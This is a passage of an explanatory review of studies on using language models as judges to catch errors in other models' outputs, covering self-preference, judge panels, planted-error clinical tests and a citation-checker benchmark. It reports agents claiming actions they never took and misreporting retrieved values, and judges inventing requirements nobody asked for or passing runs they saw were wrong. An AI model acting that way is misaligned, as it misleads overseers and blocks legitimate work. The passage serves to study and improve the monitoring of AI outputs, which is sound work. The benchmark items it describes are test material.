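One likely reason is that reasoning models already check their work while answering. Lu and colleagues searched the answers for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Qwen3 has therefore probably already checked for and missed any error left in its answer, which makes a second check by the same model less useful.

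Another possible reason is that judges favour solutions that resemble their own. Lu and colleagues converted the solutions of 12 models into numerical vectors to measure how similar each pair of models was. Judges accepted more wrong answers from generators that were more similar to them, and in cross-family pairs the gain also fell as similarity rose. This correlation doesn't prove that similarity causes the false accepts, because strong models may resemble one another and also make errors that are harder to spot.

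Gains also varied by task and were larger for mathematics and logic puzzles than for factual questions. A judge can check a completed Sudoku against the rules without solving it, but checking a fact without a source takes much the same knowledge as answering the question.

### Errors from stronger generators

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) examined generator strength more closely in *Variation in Verification*. They used 14 open models and GPT-4o, each as both generator and judge, giving 225 pairings. The questions were 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 multiple-choice knowledge questions and 901 reasoning questions. Strong generators fail mostly on hard problems, which could distort the comparison, so they compared false-accept rates only on problems that every generator had got wrong at least once in 64 attempts.

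Errors from stronger generators were harder to detect in all three subject areas and for nearly every judge. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but 83% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. If this judge accepted 95% of correct answers from both, its likelihood ratio would be about 3.0 for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.1 for Qwen3-32B. With a ratio of 1.1, filtering a generator that is right 90% of the time would raise precision only to about 91%.

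Shared errors may explain part of the fall in this example, since Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 have the same developer. But judges from other families show the same trend, which suggests that generator strength also matters by itself. In the examples Zhou and colleagues examined, weak generators often contradicted themselves, while strong ones made an early mistake and then reasoned consistently from it. In an automated count, stronger generators made fewer obvious errors.

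Problem difficulty mainly affected false rejects. Judges often work out their own answer and compare it with the one they are checking, so on a hard problem they may reject a correct solution because their own is wrong. Zhou and colleagues found this mistake in 39.1% of the false rejects on hard problems.

A bigger judge didn't reliably solve either problem. When the generator was strong, GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B gave similar gains as judges, at most about 10 points. Filtering helped weak to middling generators most. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, filtering with GPT-4o cut Gemma2-27B's lead over Gemma2-9B from 10.3 points to 2.5. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and was the only proprietary model in the test, so these limits may not apply to newer judges.

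### How much more often a model accepts its own mistakes

A model might accept many of its own wrong answers because it accepts most answers. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to separate this tendency from other causes. They asked six small open vision-language models questions about medical images from five datasets. In ordinary self-checking, the models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers on average.

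For the main test, the researchers collected 20,394 wrong answers from all six models and had every model judge every answer, which gave 122,364 verdicts. The judge started each time with a fresh prompt that did not name the generator. They then fitted a mixed-effects logistic model, a regression for yes-or-no outcomes that combines fixed effects with random variation between questions and answers:

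log-odds of accepting = judge + generator + dataset + own-answer effect + random effects

The judge term captures how lenient each model is overall, and the generator term captures how easily other models accept that model's errors. The random effects account for differences between questions, differences between answers, and questions that confuse a particular judge. The own-answer effect is each judge's extra tendency to accept a wrong answer that it wrote itself.

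The table gives this effect as an odds ratio, where 1 means no extra acceptance. The last two columns come from a separate test on 1,200 answers, half of them correct. They show how many percentage points more often each judge accepted its own answers than other models' answers, after similar adjustments.

| Judge | Odds ratio for own errors (95% interval) | Extra acceptance, own wrong answers | Extra acceptance, own correct answers |
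|---|---|---|---|
| Lingshu-7B | 2.32 (2.06–2.62) | 18.7 points | 4.8 points |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2.37 (2.11–2.67) | 5.8 points | 12.9 points |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.17 (2.81–3.58) | 14.0 points | 13.1 points |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 4.36 (3.63–5.25) | 18.1 points | 8.1 points |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5.38 (4.68–6.19) | 36.0 points | 10.0 points |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 8.53 (7.37–9.87) | 13.0 points | 14.0 points |

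If a judge had a 50% chance of accepting a wrong answer from another model, it would have a 70% chance of accepting one of its own at an odds ratio of 2.32, and a 90% chance at a ratio of 8.53. The average gaps in percentage points are smaller, partly because a judge is almost certain to accept or reject some answers no matter which model wrote them.

All six odds ratios are clearly above 1, which is strong evidence that these models accept their own mistakes more readily. The evidence that the effect is specific to mistakes is weaker. Averaged over the six judges, the extra acceptance was 17.6 points for wrong answers and 10.5 for correct ones, so much of it looks like a general preference for their own answers. The 7.1-point difference is statistically significant but depends heavily on Gemma-4, without which it would average 3.3 points. No single judge showed a significant difference after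 correction for the six tests.

Jin and colleagues had models re-answer questions they had gotten wrong, without showing them their first answers. Of 1,503 wrong answers, the models corrected 8.3%, and in 75.7% of cases the new answer repeated the original error or was compatible with it. A judge that re-answered each question and compared the results accepted about 90% of wrong answers, while a plain judge tested alongside it accepted 73%.

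Asking a narrower question helped. In a procedure called MirageCheck, the model first produces a rival answer. It then writes a neutral question about a visible detail that would distinguish the two answers, such as which side of the image a finding is on. A fresh copy of the model answers that question from the image without seeing either candidate. The original model then decides which candidate the recorded observation supports, without knowing which one came first.

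MirageCheck reduced the average false-accept rate from 73% to 40%. The paper's balanced accuracy figures imply that it also raised the share of correct answers it rejected from about 16% to 38%. The likelihood ratio still improved from about 1.15 to 1.57, so the procedure did more than make the judge stricter.

Tsui's *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports an average "blind spot" of 64.5% for errors that a model can correct when they appear in outside text but fails to correct in its own output. The average was similar, 62.8%, on tasks outside mathematics, such as logical deduction. Han cites the 64.5% figure as the share of a model's own errors that survive self-checking, but it is not a false-accept rate for all errors.

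*Self-Correction Bench* attributes much of the blind spot to training data that contain few examples of a writer stopping to correct a mistake. Forcing a phrase that signals a correction into the output showed that models could correct their mistakes but weren't doing so. A judge that receives the finished answer in a new prompt is closer to the outside-text condition, so a separate call may avoid part of the blind spot. But a new prompt alone isn't enough, because Jin and colleagues also used new prompts and still found that models favoured their own errors.

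### Checking facts from memory

A model can often recognize a fact it can't recall. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, studied how this gap arises by training eight open models on 150 invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease. The models learned to verify the facts before they could produce them. When training moved on to other material, they lost the ability to produce the facts faster than the ability to verify them.

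The same gap appears in newer commercial models. GPT-5.4 gave the right score half the time when asked for the scores of NBA games from around 2013. When asked to check a score, it accepted 80% of correct scores and 12% of altered ones. This likelihood ratio of 6.7 is much better than those in the medical-image experiment. However, the wrong scores were deliberately altered rather than guessed by the model, so the result doesn't show that GPT-5.4 would catch its own mistakes equally well.

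Outdated facts were harder to reject. When Davidson and colleagues changed the answer to an invented fact and continued training, the models gave the new answer but accepted both the old and the new one. Commercial models showed a milder version with the weekly Billboard music chart. They were less likely to reject a song that had held the stated position in a neighbouring week than to reject a random song from the top ten. The analyst's agent makes a similar mistake when it copies last year's figure, and a judge relying on memory might well accept that figure.

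The study also compared errors between GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. On past stock-market prices, each model was right more than 90% of the time, but they were both wrong on the same question more than twice as often as would be expected by chance. A second model could still help. If each model failed on 8% of questions, independent errors would coincide on 0.64% of them. At twice that rate, about 1.3%, the second model would be right on about five in six of the questions that the first got wrong.

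### Disagreement as a warning sign

A second model can be useful without giving a verdict at all. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, have it read the generator's answer and measure how improbable it finds each token, the small unit of text that a language model predicts. The measure is called cross-model perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of the answer's tokens)

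A high value means the second model would have been unlikely to write that answer, which suggests an error. The method takes one pass through the second model and needs no labelled data, but a developer still has to choose the threshold for flagging an answer.

Gorbett and Jana tested seven models with up to 8 billion parameters. They scored each signal by the chance that a random wrong answer looks more suspicious than a random correct one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, cross-model perplexity averaged 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the generator's own uncertainty. The advantage was greatest when the generator was confidently wrong. OLMo-7B's own uncertainty scored 0.50, while perplexity from Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.90.

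A judge from the generator's own family sometimes did better than one from a different family. When Llama-1B answered trivia questions from memory, perplexity from the larger Llama-3-8B scored 0.94, while perplexity from Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.74. Llama-3-8B also answered more of the questions correctly, 67% against Qwen's 59%. A judge's knowledge can apparently outweigh the benefit of a different family, at least when the generator is weak.

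The signal was less useful when the trivia questions came with a passage. In one pairing, the perplexity that Llama-3-8B assigned to its own answers scored 0.89, while cross-model perplexity from Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.77. A related measure, Qwen2.5-7B's uncertainty at each token, scored 0.88. The passages may not have been very helpful, since Llama-3-8B answered only 43% of questions correctly with them and 67% without, so it is risky to treat this test as a model of good retrieval.

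### How far these results apply to retrieval

None of the five crossed or paired experiments used an agent that searched for its own sources.

| Experiment | Tasks | Evidence given to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Mathematics, puzzles, closed knowledge questions | None beyond the question |
| Zhou and colleagues | Mathematics, multiple-choice knowledge, reasoning | Short passages in some reasoning questions |
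| Jin and colleagues | Medical image questions | The image |
| Davidson and colleagues | Invented facts, prices, scores, chart positions | None |
| Gorbett and Jana | Mathematics, multiple choice, trivia | A passage in one version of the trivia test |

A judge that has the cited document doesn't need to know the fact already, because it only has to compare two texts. The small gains on factual questions in the first experiment therefore probably understate what a judge with sources can do. The finding on false rejects may still apply, because a judge that starts by recalling its own answer could reject a recent fact that the document states correctly.

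The medical-image experiment is the closest to document checking in that the judge had the evidence, and it still accepted most errors. But reading a scan is much harder for a small model than reading a paragraph, so the false-accept rates are unlikely to carry over to documents. In a smaller comparison, Jin and colleagues found false-accept rates 22 to 34 points lower on everyday images than on medical ones.

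Using a judge from a different model family than the generator is a sensible default, but it can't correct errors in a source that both models read, so it works best alongside an independent search.

### What a panel of judges is worth

Several judges from different families might cover one another's weaknesses. Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), Han's other second-hand source, tested this with a panel of nine. The task was again a closed one, in which each item has a fixed label such as "contradiction". The study first measured how strongly the judges' errors were correlated, then calculated how many independent judges would be equally informative:

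effective votes = n / [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel is equivalent to 2.18 independent votes (95% interval 2.07 to 2.31). At the same correlation, the panel would stay below 2.6 independent votes no matter how many judges were added.

All nine judges were right on 29% of the items, and all nine were wrong on 5.1%, or 51 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of items that all nine got wrong would have been less than one. No voting rule can recover the right answer on those 51 items, because no judge gave it.

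*SynthAVE* (2026), a system for labelling e-commerce data, gives a similar result: its panel of 21 combinations of models and prompts was worth about 2.6 independent votes. The error correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. By the same formula, three judges from one family would be worth about 1.5 independent votes, and three from different families about 1.8. Changing the family therefore helps more than changing the prompt. The panel was still more accurate than any of its members.

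These correlations vary across tests, and one with planted errors found little overlap among the errors of three frontier judges. Effective votes also combine false accepts and false rejects in one number, so they can't show which voting rule a filter should use.

### Any rejection, or a majority?

A panel of judges can remove a finding when any judge rejects it or only when most do. Both rules help less when the judges share errors than when their errors are independent.

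To see by how much, take the earlier example in which each judge accepts 10% of blatant errors and 90% of subtle ones, with three blatant errors for every subtle one. Suppose that each judge also rejects 1% of ordinary correct findings, but 41% of the one in ten that have unusual wording. The average error rates are still 30% and 5%. At a base rate of 10%, three such judges give these results:

| Rule | False-accept rate | False-reject rate | Output precision | Flag precision |
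|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 30% | 5% | 96.6% | 61% |
| Any of three rejects | 18.3% | 10.6% | 97.8% | 46% |
| Majority of three rejects | 26.4% | 3.7% | 97.0% | 69% |

With independent judges, the "any" rule reached an output precision of 99.7%, and majority voting had a flag precision of 92%. When the judges shared errors, the "any" rule added only 1.2 points of precision over a single judge and lost about twice as many correct findings. Majority voting improved slightly on a single judge in every column.

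In *CLAIMDB*, Theologitis, Dammu and colleagues (2026) used the stricter rule to clean a benchmark for checking claims against databases, discarding a claim if any judge raised a single objection. GPT-5 wrote the claims, and the researchers left OpenAI models off the panel because models tend to prefer their own output. The judges were Microsoft's Phi-4, xAI's Grok-3-mini and Mistral Small. Each saw the correct database answer and checked, among other things, whether the claim had the right label and made sense by itself. The researchers told the judges to answer "no" if unsure.

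In a test on 150 human-labelled claims, the panel caught all four defective ones. Four cases are too few to establish a high detection rate, and by the Clopper–Pearson method the result is compatible with a true rate as low as 47%. On the full set, the panel discarded about 14% of claims. If 4 in 150 is typical of that set, fewer than one in five of the discarded claims had a real defect, although this estimate is also rough. Theologitis and colleagues deliberately accepted the loss of sound claims, and they don't report what a majority rule would have done.

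The strict rule makes sense for a benchmark because GPT-5 can easily write more claims. A research agent can't replace a lost finding so easily, and its judges won't be given the correct answer. One compromise is to delete the findings that a majority of judges reject and have a person review those that only one judge rejects. In the example above, the person would review about 70 of every 1,000 findings, and only about eight of those 70 would be wrong.

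## Tests with planted errors and expert labels: what judges miss

In most of the paired-model experiments, the judge had no source to consult. To test judges that have a source, researchers need outputs whose errors they already know. They can plant an error in a correct output or have people label ordinary outputs, then count the wrong outputs that the judge accepts and the correct ones that it rejects.

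Planted errors make it easier to count a judge's misses accurately, because the researcher knows exactly what is wrong with each faulty output. Each faulty output also has a correct original that differs in only one detail, so a judge can't score well by flagging everything. However, invented errors may be easier or harder to spot than those a generator makes. Expert-labelled outputs contain natural errors, but the experts have to find them first, and an output whose error they overlook counts as correct.

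### Seeing the answer, and seeing the full record

In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), Ghafouri tested judges on the work of AI agents in MedAgentBench, a simulated hospital record system where agents look up results and order drugs, tests and referrals. Ghafouri started with 193 correct runs, 137 by agents and 56 scripted, all of which had passed the benchmark's grader and a stricter rule-based checker. Ghafouri then copied these runs and changed one thing in each copy, making 416 faulty runs with eight types of fault, such as an order for the wrong patient. Six open-weight judges (models that anyone can download) read the correct and faulty runs separately.

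The main measure, Δ, compares each faulty run with its original:

Δ = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their correct originals flagged

A judge that flags everything or flags at random scores 0, and a perfect judge scores 1. Ghafouri also varied how much of each run the judges could see. The table gives averages for the six judges when they were instructed to examine each step.

| The judge sees | Δ if the fault leaves the final answer unchanged | Δ if it changes the answer | False-reject rate |
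|---|---|---|---|
| The task and the final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| Also the agent's actions | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| Also the record system's responses | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| Also the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

Judges that saw only the final answer flagged about half of the correct runs and about the same share of the faulty ones. When a fault left the answer unchanged, no judge could have told the faulty run from the correct one, because it received identical text for both. For example, an agent might place an order without first looking up the laboratory result that should justify it, yet end with the same message. The judges did no better when the fault changed the answer, because they had nothing to compare it with. A filter like this would discard about half of a pipeline's findings without making the rest any more accurate.

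The agent's actions alone didn't show the judges what it had found. Adding the system's responses cut the false-reject rate from 39% to 7% and helped especially with misreported values, for which Δ rose by 0.64. Adding the agent's reasoning didn't improve the overall score, and it lowered Δ for misreported values by 0.18. Ghafouri doesn't establish why, but reasoning that repeats a wrong value could make that value look better supported. For a research agent, this suggests giving the judge the search log and the retrieved text but not the agent's reasoning.

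### Which faults got through

Even with the full record, the judges caught some faults far more often than others. The table shows the share of each type of fault they caught, along with the rule-based checker's results.

| Fault | Average judge | Majority of six judges | Rule-based checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong unit | 99% | 100% | 30% |
| Wrong patient | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong test, drug or referral code | 95% | 100% | 0% |
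| Skipped laboratory check | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or low | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Action reported but never taken | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Laboratory result ignored | 78% | 85% | 100% |
| Misreported value | 49% | 35% | 70% |
| All faults | 84% | 87% | 71% |

Of these errors, the misreported value is closest to a research agent's hallucination, because the agent states a number that contradicts what it retrieved. The average judge accepted about half of the misreported values. Majority voting did worse, since a majority can't catch an error that most judges miss. Some judges apparently detected the mismatch and passed the run anyway. Nine of the 40 "safe" verdicts that Ghafouri reviewed included an explanation that the reported value contradicted the record. A developer can address this kind of miss by telling the judge to reject any run with a mismatch.

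The 95% for skipped laboratory checks overstates how well the judges distinguish faulty runs from correct ones. Ghafouri reports a Δ between 0.45 and 0.74 for faults that involve missing steps or misused evidence. If Δ was at most 0.74, judges that flagged 95% of the faulty runs must also have flagged at least a fifth of the correct originals.

The rule-based checker and the judges each caught faults that the other missed. Together, the checker and a majority of the judges caught 97% of the faults. This test can't measure how often the checker rejects correct runs, because a run had to pass the checker to count as correct.

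The six judges also differed in how strict they were, although they had the same instructions and records. The last two columns apply their error rates to a pipeline in which 10% of outputs are wrong.

| Judge | False-accept rate | False-reject rate | Output precision | Flag precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 120B | 4% | 14% | 99.5% | 43% |
| Qwen3 32B | 11% | 5% | 98.7% | 66% |
| Qwen3 8B | 13% | 13% | 98.4% | 43% |
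| Gemma 3 27B | 15% | 3% | 98.3% | 76% |
| MedGemma 27B | 22% | 3% | 97.5% | 74% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 29% | 1% | 96.8% | 89% |

Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B tie for the highest Δ, at 0.81. But a developer who wants the cleanest output would choose gpt-oss 120B, and one who deletes flagged findings without a human check might prefer gpt-oss 20B, which flags almost no correct findings. MedGemma, a version of Gemma 3 tuned for medicine, did worse than the general model. It missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, while every other judge caught all nine.

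### Partial evidence and invented requirements

Clinical orders are short and precise, whereas a research report can run to thousands of words and meet a requirement only in part. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), Peng, Qi and colleagues tested 18 judges on 2,458 cases. Each case pairs a research report, or the complete record of a coding agent's work, with one rubric, a single requirement the output should meet. The researchers planted no errors. Two groups of people independently labelled every case and agreed on 90.4%, and the researchers rechecked the rest.

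Each judge's score is its balanced accuracy, which is 100% minus the average of its false-accept and false-reject rates. The best judge of research reports, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 94.7%, and the best judge of coding records, GPT-5.4, scored 89.4%. Human annotators averaged 94.5% and 90.5% against the final labels, so the best judges were about as accurate as people. Nearly every model scored lower on coding records than on reports. The coding records averaged about 49,000 tokens and the reports about 7,000, which suggests that a full record helps less when the relevant step is hard to find. In a smaller test, every judge lost accuracy, often ten points or more, when one prompt asked about four or five coding requirements.

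Peng and colleagues then read the frontier models' wrong verdicts and found two main patterns. In the first, the judge treated partial evidence as full support, which produces false accepts. In their example, condensed from a real case, an agent had a hidden instruction never to reveal secret keys or mention that rule. When a user asked for a key, the agent refused but cited the rule. The requirement was that the agent not disclose its instructions, but the judge passed the agent because it had kept the key secret. In the second pattern, the judge added requirements of its own, such as specific wording that nobody had asked for, which produces false rejects.

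A judge's strictness could depend on the task. On coding records, GPT-5.4 often treated optional conditions as compulsory, while Gemini and Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes overlooked missing steps. On research reports, GPT-5.4 became more lenient and accepted near-matches, Gemini stayed lenient, and Claude was the strictest. A developer therefore can't assume that a judge's error rates on one task will hold for another.

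These three judges also made mostly different mistakes. The average overlap between two judges' errors was 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding records. The paper gives no formula, but overlap usually means the errors both judges make as a share of the errors either makes. If so, independent judges with similar error rates would overlap by about 4% on the research reports, so these judges share more errors than chance would produce. But when one is wrong, another would be right about seven times in ten. A second frontier judge is therefore more useful here than Kohli's panel would suggest, in which nine judges amounted to about two independent votes.

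### The right fact about the wrong item

Agents can also attach facts to the wrong item, an error similar to the misattributed numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues found. In *Phantom Merge*, Zhu, Guo and Dong (2026) studied agents that choose one item from several and then make claims about it that the item's own evidence doesn't support. A shopping agent might give the jacket it picks another jacket's waterproof rating. It might also treat the user's request as a fact, telling a user who asked for a waterproof jacket that the chosen one is waterproof when its product page never mentions this. In a third type of error, the claim contradicts the product page.

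Checking whether the agent chose a suitable item doesn't catch these errors. In a shopping test that the researchers weighted towards cases with several items, Qwen3-32B made at least one of these errors in 55.6% of the runs in which it completed the task correctly. In most of the errors, the model stated something the user had asked for as if it were a fact.

The researchers compared checkers on 274 human-labelled claims from these shopping runs, 156 of which were wrong. The last two columns of the table again use an assumed base rate of 10%.

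| Checker | Errors caught | Correct claims lost | Output precision | Flag precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM, chosen item only | 59% | 15% | 94.9% | 30% |
| LLM, any source | 63% | 11% | 95.6% | 39% |
| LLM, cite or drop | 79% | 21% | 97.1% | 29% |
| DeBERTa | 84% | 40% | 97.1% | 19% |
| Internal-state probe | 92% | 37% | 98.6% | 22% |

The paper describes the three LLM judges only briefly and doesn't name the model behind them. Going by their labels, the first compares a claim with the chosen item's evidence, the second accepts support from any source, and the third must cite support or drop the claim. The gap between the first two is too small to mean much with so few claims. Requiring a citation caught more errors but nearly doubled the loss of correct claims compared with the any-source judge.

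A judge's catch rate is hard to interpret without its false-reject rate. DeBERTa, a small model trained to test whether one text follows from another, caught more errors than the cite-or-drop judge, but it also rejected almost twice as many correct claims, and the claims it accepted were no more accurate.

The probe is a simple classifier rather than a judge in the usual sense, and it reads the generator's internal state just before the generator writes the claimed value. In a stronger version, Zhu and colleagues combined this signal with a second one and caught 87% of the errors while losing 10% of the correct claims. This version clearly outperforms all of the LLM judges, but it requires labelled training data and access to the generator's internals.

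They also compared ways of handling the flagged claims. Deleting them reduced the number of claims to 36% of the original, while rewriting them from the chosen item's own evidence, where possible, reduced it to 59%. Both methods cut the share of runs with an error from 51.4% to 5.3%. On telecom support tasks, however, 47.6% of runs still had an error after rewriting, compared with 1.6% after deletion. The researchers measured these remaining errors with their own detector and some manual checks, so the true rates could be higher.

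### What is missing from the text

Judges can miss omissions because the output contains no statement to compare with the source. Ghafouri cites a study by Fox and colleagues of AI-written clinical notes, in which judges detected added and altered content but did little better than chance on omissions.

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, found the same weakness when models checked explanations of moral judgements about images. They took sound step-by-step explanations and removed an essential step, inserted a contradiction or added an invented detail. Six models caught 70–94% of the contradictions and 50–88% of the invented details, but only 30–68% of the omissions.

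Repeated checks didn't help much. In a smaller test with 50 explanations per type of error, the researchers asked for a verdict on each explanation five times. A single check caught 28.4% of the omissions. Five independent checks would have caught about 81% at least once, but these five caught only 42%. All five checks missed the other 58%, and consistent misses like these limit precision in Han's model.

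People also missed omissions more often than other errors. In a test where 800 crowd workers each read one explanation, 39.4% of those given an explanation with an omission reported an error, compared with 69.0% for contradictions and 66.3% for invented details. Of those given a sound explanation, 15.5% reported an error. Sending doubtful findings to human reviewers may therefore do little to recover missing information unless the reviewers have a list of what to look for. Confident wording lowered the share of workers who reported an error from 47.0% to 40.5%.

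In a research pipeline, the same weakness could let through a finding that leaves out the condition under which a result holds.

### Prompt wording as a hidden threshold

Park and colleagues also tried three prompts on the same task. One asked generally whether the reasoning contained an error, one described the types of error, and one asked specifically about omissions. The rates for omissions changed a great deal between prompts, while those for contradictions and invented details hardly changed. The last two columns assume that 10% of the explanations have an omission and the rest are sound.

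| Prompt | Omissions caught | False-reject rate | Output precision | Flag precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General question | 31% | 20% | 91.3% | 15% |
| Types of error described | 79% | 20% | 97.2% | 31% |
| Omissions targeted | 90% | 50% | 97.8% | 17% |

Describing the types of error helped the judge catch many more omissions without rejecting any more sound explanations. Targeting omissions mostly made the judge more likely to reject any explanation, sound or not. Per 1,000 explanations, it would catch 11 more omissions than with the second prompt but reject 270 more sound explanations.

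A prompt can therefore act as a threshold hidden from the developer. Unlike the numerical threshold of Badshah and colleagues, a phrase such as "reject if unsure" changes the error rates by an unknown amount. Anyone who reports only the share of errors caught could raise that share by rewording the prompt. The paper is inconsistent about whether its main results came from the general question or the second prompt, so the 30–68% range for omissions is hard to interpret.

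The same instruction can affect two judges in opposite ways. When Peng and colleagues told judges to accept only explicit and complete evidence, Qwen3.5-27B's balanced accuracy on coding records rose by 11.8 points, while Kimi K2.6's fell by 9.2. One plausible explanation is that Qwen had been too lenient and Kimi had not. The test used only a fifth of the benchmark, and the coding cases included few unmet requirements, so a handful of verdicts could shift a score by several points.

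Prompt wording affects citation checkers too, but not always by much. In the clinical study, changing the instructions moved Δ by at most 0.10 once the evidence was fixed, far less than adding the record system's responses did. A developer with a weak judge should therefore check the evidence the judge receives before revising the prompt. Superficial features of a text, such as its wording or the order of its parts, can also mislead a judge.

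### Agreement with radiologists

Expert labels are especially valuable in medicine, where a small change of meaning can matter. In *Key aspects of fine-tuning and applying LLM-as-a-judge for clinical data summaries*, Borisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026) had six models summarize the Russian-language records of 30 patients for radiologists. Groups of three radiologists agreed on whether each of the 180 summaries contained information not in the record. Six judges with 21 to 33 billion parameters, compressed to run on two graphics cards, then answered the same question.

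Agreement on hallucinations ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 on Kendall's coefficient of concordance, which runs from 0 to 1, while agreement on the relevance of the summaries reached 0.76. The hallucination scores are weaker than they look because unrelated rankings score about 0.5 on average when the coefficient compares only two sets of ratings, such as those of a judge and an expert group. Tied ratings, which are unavoidable with yes-or-no labels, also lower the value unless the calculation corrects for them, and the paper doesn't mention a correction. The scores therefore can't provide false-accept or false-reject rates, but they give little reason to trust these judges. More detailed instructions raised agreement for three judges and lowered it for the other three.

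The published examples show errors in both directions. The judge accepted one summary's statement that a patient abused alcohol, which was not in the record. In another case, it wrongly flagged a chest X-ray from April 2025 as missing from the record. A third disagreement was partly about definitions. The judge flagged a summary for changing "squamous cell carcinoma of the lung" to "non-small-cell lung cancer". Squamous cell carcinoma is a type of non-small-cell lung cancer, so the summary was medically correct but less specific than the record.

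Borisov and colleagues advise against using LLM judges to detect hallucinations, especially in complex medical text. Their results support that advice for small, compressed models working in Russian, but provide much less evidence about larger judges or judges that check one claim at a time instead of a whole summary.

### Whether planted errors resemble natural ones

The planted faults resemble real agent errors in some respects. Ghafouri ran the rule-based checker on 1,260 unmodified agent runs, and 25% broke at least one rule. The most common problems were similar to the planted faults: missing laboratory checks, incorrect orders, and actions that the agent reported but never submitted. The checker flagged nine of the 587 runs that the benchmark's grader had passed. In each of the nine, the agent was right not to place an order but had never looked up the result that justified the decision.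 However, this comparison can reveal only errors that the rules cover, and the checker caught none of the planted wrong codes.

The mix of errors is less realistic. Ghafouri planted 60 examples of most types of fault, and an average over equal groups doesn't predict performance when one type is much more common than the others. Park and colleagues found that omissions were the most common error in unmodified explanations from all six models, although they used another model to count them. In their repeated test, the judge caught 100% of contradictions, 95.6% of invented details and 28.4% of omissions, an average of 75%. If omissions made up 60% of the errors and the other two types 20% each, the judge would catch 56% of all errors.

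Some planted errors may not be errors. Park and colleagues acknowledge that readers may have considered a deleted step too obvious to mention, in which case accepting the explanation was reasonable. Human annotators confirmed the intended error in 95.8% of a sample, but an annotator who knows what to look for may notice a gap that wouldn't matter to an ordinary reader.

Most importantly, a planted fault doesn't come from a weakness that the generator shares with a similar judge. This may be why Ghafouri found no tendency for judges to favour runs from their own model family after accounting for the type of fault, whereas the models that Jin and colleagues tested accepted their own mistakes more readily. Tests with planted errors are useful for comparing judges and prompts and for finding the types of error they miss, but they probably underestimate the false-accept rate when the generator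 and judge are similar.

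## A benchmark of citation checkers: false alarms at realistic error rates

Nearly all the references in an ordinary paper are genuine, whereas faulty runs outnumbered correct ones by about two to one in Ghafouri's clinical test. Kim and colleagues built *HALLMARK* to measure the false accepts and false rejects of citation checkers. It covers only a reference's details, such as its title, authors and venue (the conference or journal), and not whether the cited paper supports the claim beside it.

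### Valid entries and 14 types of error

The benchmark has 2,526 entries in BibTeX, a common file format for reference lists. The 1,036 valid entries come almost entirely from DBLP, a computer science bibliography, and describe papers from five machine-learning conferences held between 2021 and 2023. The researchers kept an entry only if at least two databases listed its title and its authors matched its venue. If the entry had a DOI, a permanent identifier that many publishers assign to papers, that also had to work.

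The other 1,490 entries are false. The researchers made most of them by changing details of real references. They also had GPT-5.1 write fictional references, discarding about 12% of these because they matched real papers. They built some entries by hand to evade particular checks, and collected 108 hallucinated references from published papers. The 14 error types fall into three levels, according to how much work a person would need to find them:

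- Easy errors need one check at most, such as a DOI that leads nowhere, an invented conference, placeholder authors or a year in the future.
- Medium errors show up when a person compares several details, as when a real title has another paper's authors.
- Hard errors include wholly invented but realistic papers and titles that are off by a word or two, such as "Attention Is All You Want" instead of "Attention Is All You Need".

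Even these labels needed correcting, because an audit found 52 real papers among the entries labelled as hallucinated. Three LLMs later judged those 52 papers without seeing the labels, and their majority verdict was right on only 33%, so a panel of LLMs would have repeated most of the mistakes.

The benchmark's mix of errors also differs from that in published papers. Of 72 real cases the researchers classified, 40 were wholly invented papers, whereas the benchmark has roughly equal numbers of each type. About 79% of the real cases had more than one wrong detail, compared with 13% of the benchmark's altered references. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 95% of entries with several wrong details and 88% of those with one, so its benchmark score may slightly understate how well it detects natural errors.

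### Judges working from memory

In the main test, twelve LLMs judged 1,119 of the entries, 513 valid and 606 false. Each judge received one entry at a time, with definitions of the error types, and labeled it valid, hallucinated or uncertain. The judges had no search tool, so they could check entries only against what they had learned in training.

The table gives results for four judges, excluding their few uncertain verdicts. The false-reject rate is the benchmark's "false positive rate". The last two columns apply Bayes' rule at a base rate of 2%, which the researchers treat as realistic for a conference.

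| Judge | False entries caught | False-reject rate | Flag precision | Output precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 16.3% (1 in 6) | 98.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 16.1% | 10.4% (1 in 10) | 99.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% | 4.0% (1 in 25) | 99.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | 2.6% (1 in 39) | 99.4% |

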